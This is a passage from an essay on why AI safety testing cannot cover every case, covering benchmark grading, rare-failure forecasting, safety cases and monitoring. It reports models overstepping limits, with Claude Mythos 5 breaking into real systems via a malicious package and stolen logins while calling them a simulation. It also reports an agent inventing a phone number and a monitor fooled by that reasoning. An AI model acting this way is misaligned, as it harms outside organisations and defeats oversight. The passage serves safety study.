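Why, then, do finished models still guess? Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade them. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Even a blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure can then expect

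0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1

point from answering and zero from abstaining.

For factual questions, this is a strong reply to the open-world argument. Gaps in the data do little harm if the model detects them and declines to answer, which is much safer than stopping a car on a fast road. But a model may fail to detect a gap. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Rewarding abstention should reduce such guesses, but nobody can test a model on every question a user might ask.

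### Failures too rare to show up in tests

A safety test for a language model typically contains hundreds or thousands of prompts, while a popular model answers billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that such a small test is unlikely to reveal. Their paper, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, comes mainly from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

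A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal 999 times and a dangerous answer once. The probability that a prompt produces a specified bad behaviour is its elicitation probability. For a specific output, developers can calculate this directly from the model, without waiting for the output to occur. They can therefore estimate how close each prompt came to causing a failure even when nothing went wrong in the test, and do so more precisely than road tests allow.

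Jones and colleagues found that if p is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, then −ln p shrinks by roughly the same factor each time n grows tenfold. They fit this pattern to the ten riskiest test prompts and extend it to larger n. In the invented example below, −ln p halves at each step.

| Risk level of prompt | −ln p | Chance of bad output | How obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
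| Riskiest 1 in 100 | 16 | 1 in 8.9 million | measured |
| Riskiest 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 | measured |
| Riskiest 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 | forecast |
| Riskiest 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 | forecast |

Developers who ran 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly see no failure, but according to the forecast, 100,000 prompts would probably include one that fails about one in every seven times it is run.

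To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated large sets of prompts that sought dangerous chemical or biological information, and forecast the worst result in a large set from a small one. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that assumed a bell curve did so 72% of the time. This matters because an underestimate can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, with an average error of five percentage points.

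An estimate that could be off by a factor of ten in either direction is rough, but it is far better than treating a clean test as proof of safety. The method also doesn't require anyone to list the dangerous prompts in advance, but someone has to name the dangerous behaviour, so it can't be used to predict kinds of harm nobody has thought of.

The forecasts also assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers. Jones and colleagues did not study people who adapt their prompts to the model's weaknesses, or users who apply it to new tasks. Their largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many prompts as the tests behind them, but a billion real prompts is a million times as many as 1,000 test prompts. They expect the pattern to hold at that scale, but checking would have been too expensive.

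### The simulation that was real

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to find a piece of information hidden on a target machine in a fictional scenario. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but it did because of a configuration mistake. Anthropic had found three of the incidents by July in a review of 141,006 test runs. It found the fourth in August, and a later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

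The most worrying incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its intended scope.

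The testers had plainly missed a condition, but missing training data may not have caused the failure. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from several points in the incident after adding clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified its target as a real company and attacked it anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. These failures resemble that of the Waymo car that detected deep water and carried on. Anthropic attributes its models' failures to biased reasoning and recklessness, and had already seen milder forms of both.

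Many of Anthropic's training exercises take place in simulations, so a model that concludes "this is a simulation" during training is usually right. Anthropic thinks this may have biased its models towards that conclusion whenever they are uncertain.

It also compared versions of a model that had been trained differently, which outsiders can't do for robotaxis. Starting from a half-trained version of Mythos 5, it continued the training with a wider range of exercises that teach a model to respect limits. In some such exercises, the task is impossible and the model earns a reward only for giving up. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 in simulated tests, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The wider range of exercises evidently helped without reproducing the exact circumstances of the incidents, which is evidence for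 generalisation, though the improved model still showed the fault.

Anthropic has since added a simulated version of the exercise to its tests. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. In all of these runs, the model's reasoning correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. Simulated tests can vary almost any condition, but they can't make the consequences real.

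Testing on the live internet avoids that problem but can cause the harm that the test is meant to detect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorised actions in that test too. Anthropic acknowledges in its assessment that "the space of conditions in which a model might act misaligned is vast".

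### An ODD for each application

One response, proposed by Khlaaf (2023) in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, is to assess a general-purpose model's risks separately for each intended use. Khlaaf argues that these models have too many applications and no defined operating envelope, which has made their risks intractable to evaluate. Aviation regulators, by comparison, approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than certifying a generic vehicle for every purpose.

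The proposed ODD has five main categories: the application, the people involved, the ways harm can arise, legally protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the assets at risk. The people involved include users, those who label the data, and those the outputs describe. Assessors work through every category, including those that don't look risky, to find hazards they might otherwise overlook.

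This would work quite well for a hospital that uses a model only to summarise discharge letters, because the hospital can control who uses the model and which documents go into it, and can require a doctor to check every summary. It would help much less with a public chat assistant, because entries such as "law" and "human health" are at least as broad as "pedestrians" in a road ODD, and users can type anything under either heading.

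Restricting what a model can do is often easier than restricting what people ask it. A model that can only display text to a doctor can't email a patient, whatever the letter contains. But somebody has to enforce the restriction. In the 2026 incidents, the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, although the configuration allowed it.

### Everything in the whole wide world

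Developers usually compare general-purpose models on benchmarks, which are sets of test questions or tasks with a method of scoring. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares the most ambitious benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book. The museum is supposed to show everything in the whole wide world, and its rooms include a Tall Hall and a Carrot Room. At the end, the Muppet Grover opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

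Raji and colleagues argue that no dataset can measure general ability, because every dataset is finite, specific and tied to a context. Their examples are ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images that one of its creators called an attempt to map the entire world of objects, and GLUE, a set of English language tasks. They also object that developers chose many of the tasks because the material was easy to obtain, rather than basing the choice on a theory of vision or language.

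This is close to the open-world argument, applied to test data. The test set's finite size is the weaker part of the case, since pollsters can learn about millions of voters from a sample of a thousand, provided they know which population they are sampling. Nobody has defined the population of all tasks that involve understanding language, so we can't use a high GLUE score to estimate performance across all of them. Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for narrower purposes.

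A newer approach is to give AI agents a few long tasks in real settings and study the records closely, as Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. They had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, but the records showed that it had invented a phone number for Apple's review process. A benchmark that checked only whether the app worked would have missed this.

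Kapoor and colleagues concede that such tests are hard to repeat and provide little evidence of how reliably an agent performs. One success is enough to refute a claim that a model can't do something dangerous, but a failure doesn't prove the claim, because the testers may have given the model too little time or the wrong tools.

### Safety cases without complete data

Developers of frontier models, the most capable models, generally don't claim that their training data is complete. They base their safety arguments on what the model can do, what restrains it, and who monitors it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives two kinds of example. A developer may argue that a system is incapable of serious harm however anyone uses it, or that it is capable of such harm but controls prevent it.

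An argument from incapability is attractive because it covers every prompt, including prompts nobody has imagined. The argument that a slow, light delivery robot can't hit anyone very hard likewise covers every situation the robot might meet. But the robot's limits follow from physics, while developers infer a model's limits from a finite number of tests.

The strength of the inference depends on the type of harm. In a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) was strongly reassured about harms that would require long, reliable work without detection, but less so about one-off actions. A model that completes each step of a plan correctly 99% of the time will get through 100 steps only 37% of the time. A single harmful action needs only one unusual prompt, so the open-world argument applies most directly to this kind of harm. Incapability is also a temporary defence. If reliability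 rises to 99.9% per step, the same plan succeeds 90% of the time. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the later Claude Opus 4.6 still cited limited reliability on complex tasks as part of its case that the model could not undermine its own safety assessment.

As models improve, more of the case for their safety has to rest on safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review of the company's 2026 safety policy, Anthropic commits to classifier guards, access controls and security controls once a model reaches its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A classifier guard is a separate model that screens for dangerous requests or answers. Nobody can prove that its training data is complete, as with a car's monitor for unfamiliar scenes, but its task is narrower than that of the model it guards. Access controls don't depend on training data.

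Monitoring can catch problems that nobody predicted, though often only after they begin. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that monitoring mainly detects and escalates problems, so it reduces risk only if somebody responds in time. Monitoring signals also go out of date as models and users change. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the records of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Other monitors, which Anthropic had built to block attempts to leave a test environment, caught the behaviour reliably.

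Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to how developers combine these pieces. In their view, frontier safety cases present a model as safe to release because the developer looked for problems at that point and found none. Like Koopman, they point to aircraft engineers, who rely on careful design and treat testing as one step among many. Feakins and colleagues want AI safety cases to cover a model's whole life, from choices about training data to retirement.

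Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises in respecting limits and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers removing the exercises a mistake. The release tests gave little warning of this, but Anthropic would have had to justify the decision in a safety case that covered training.
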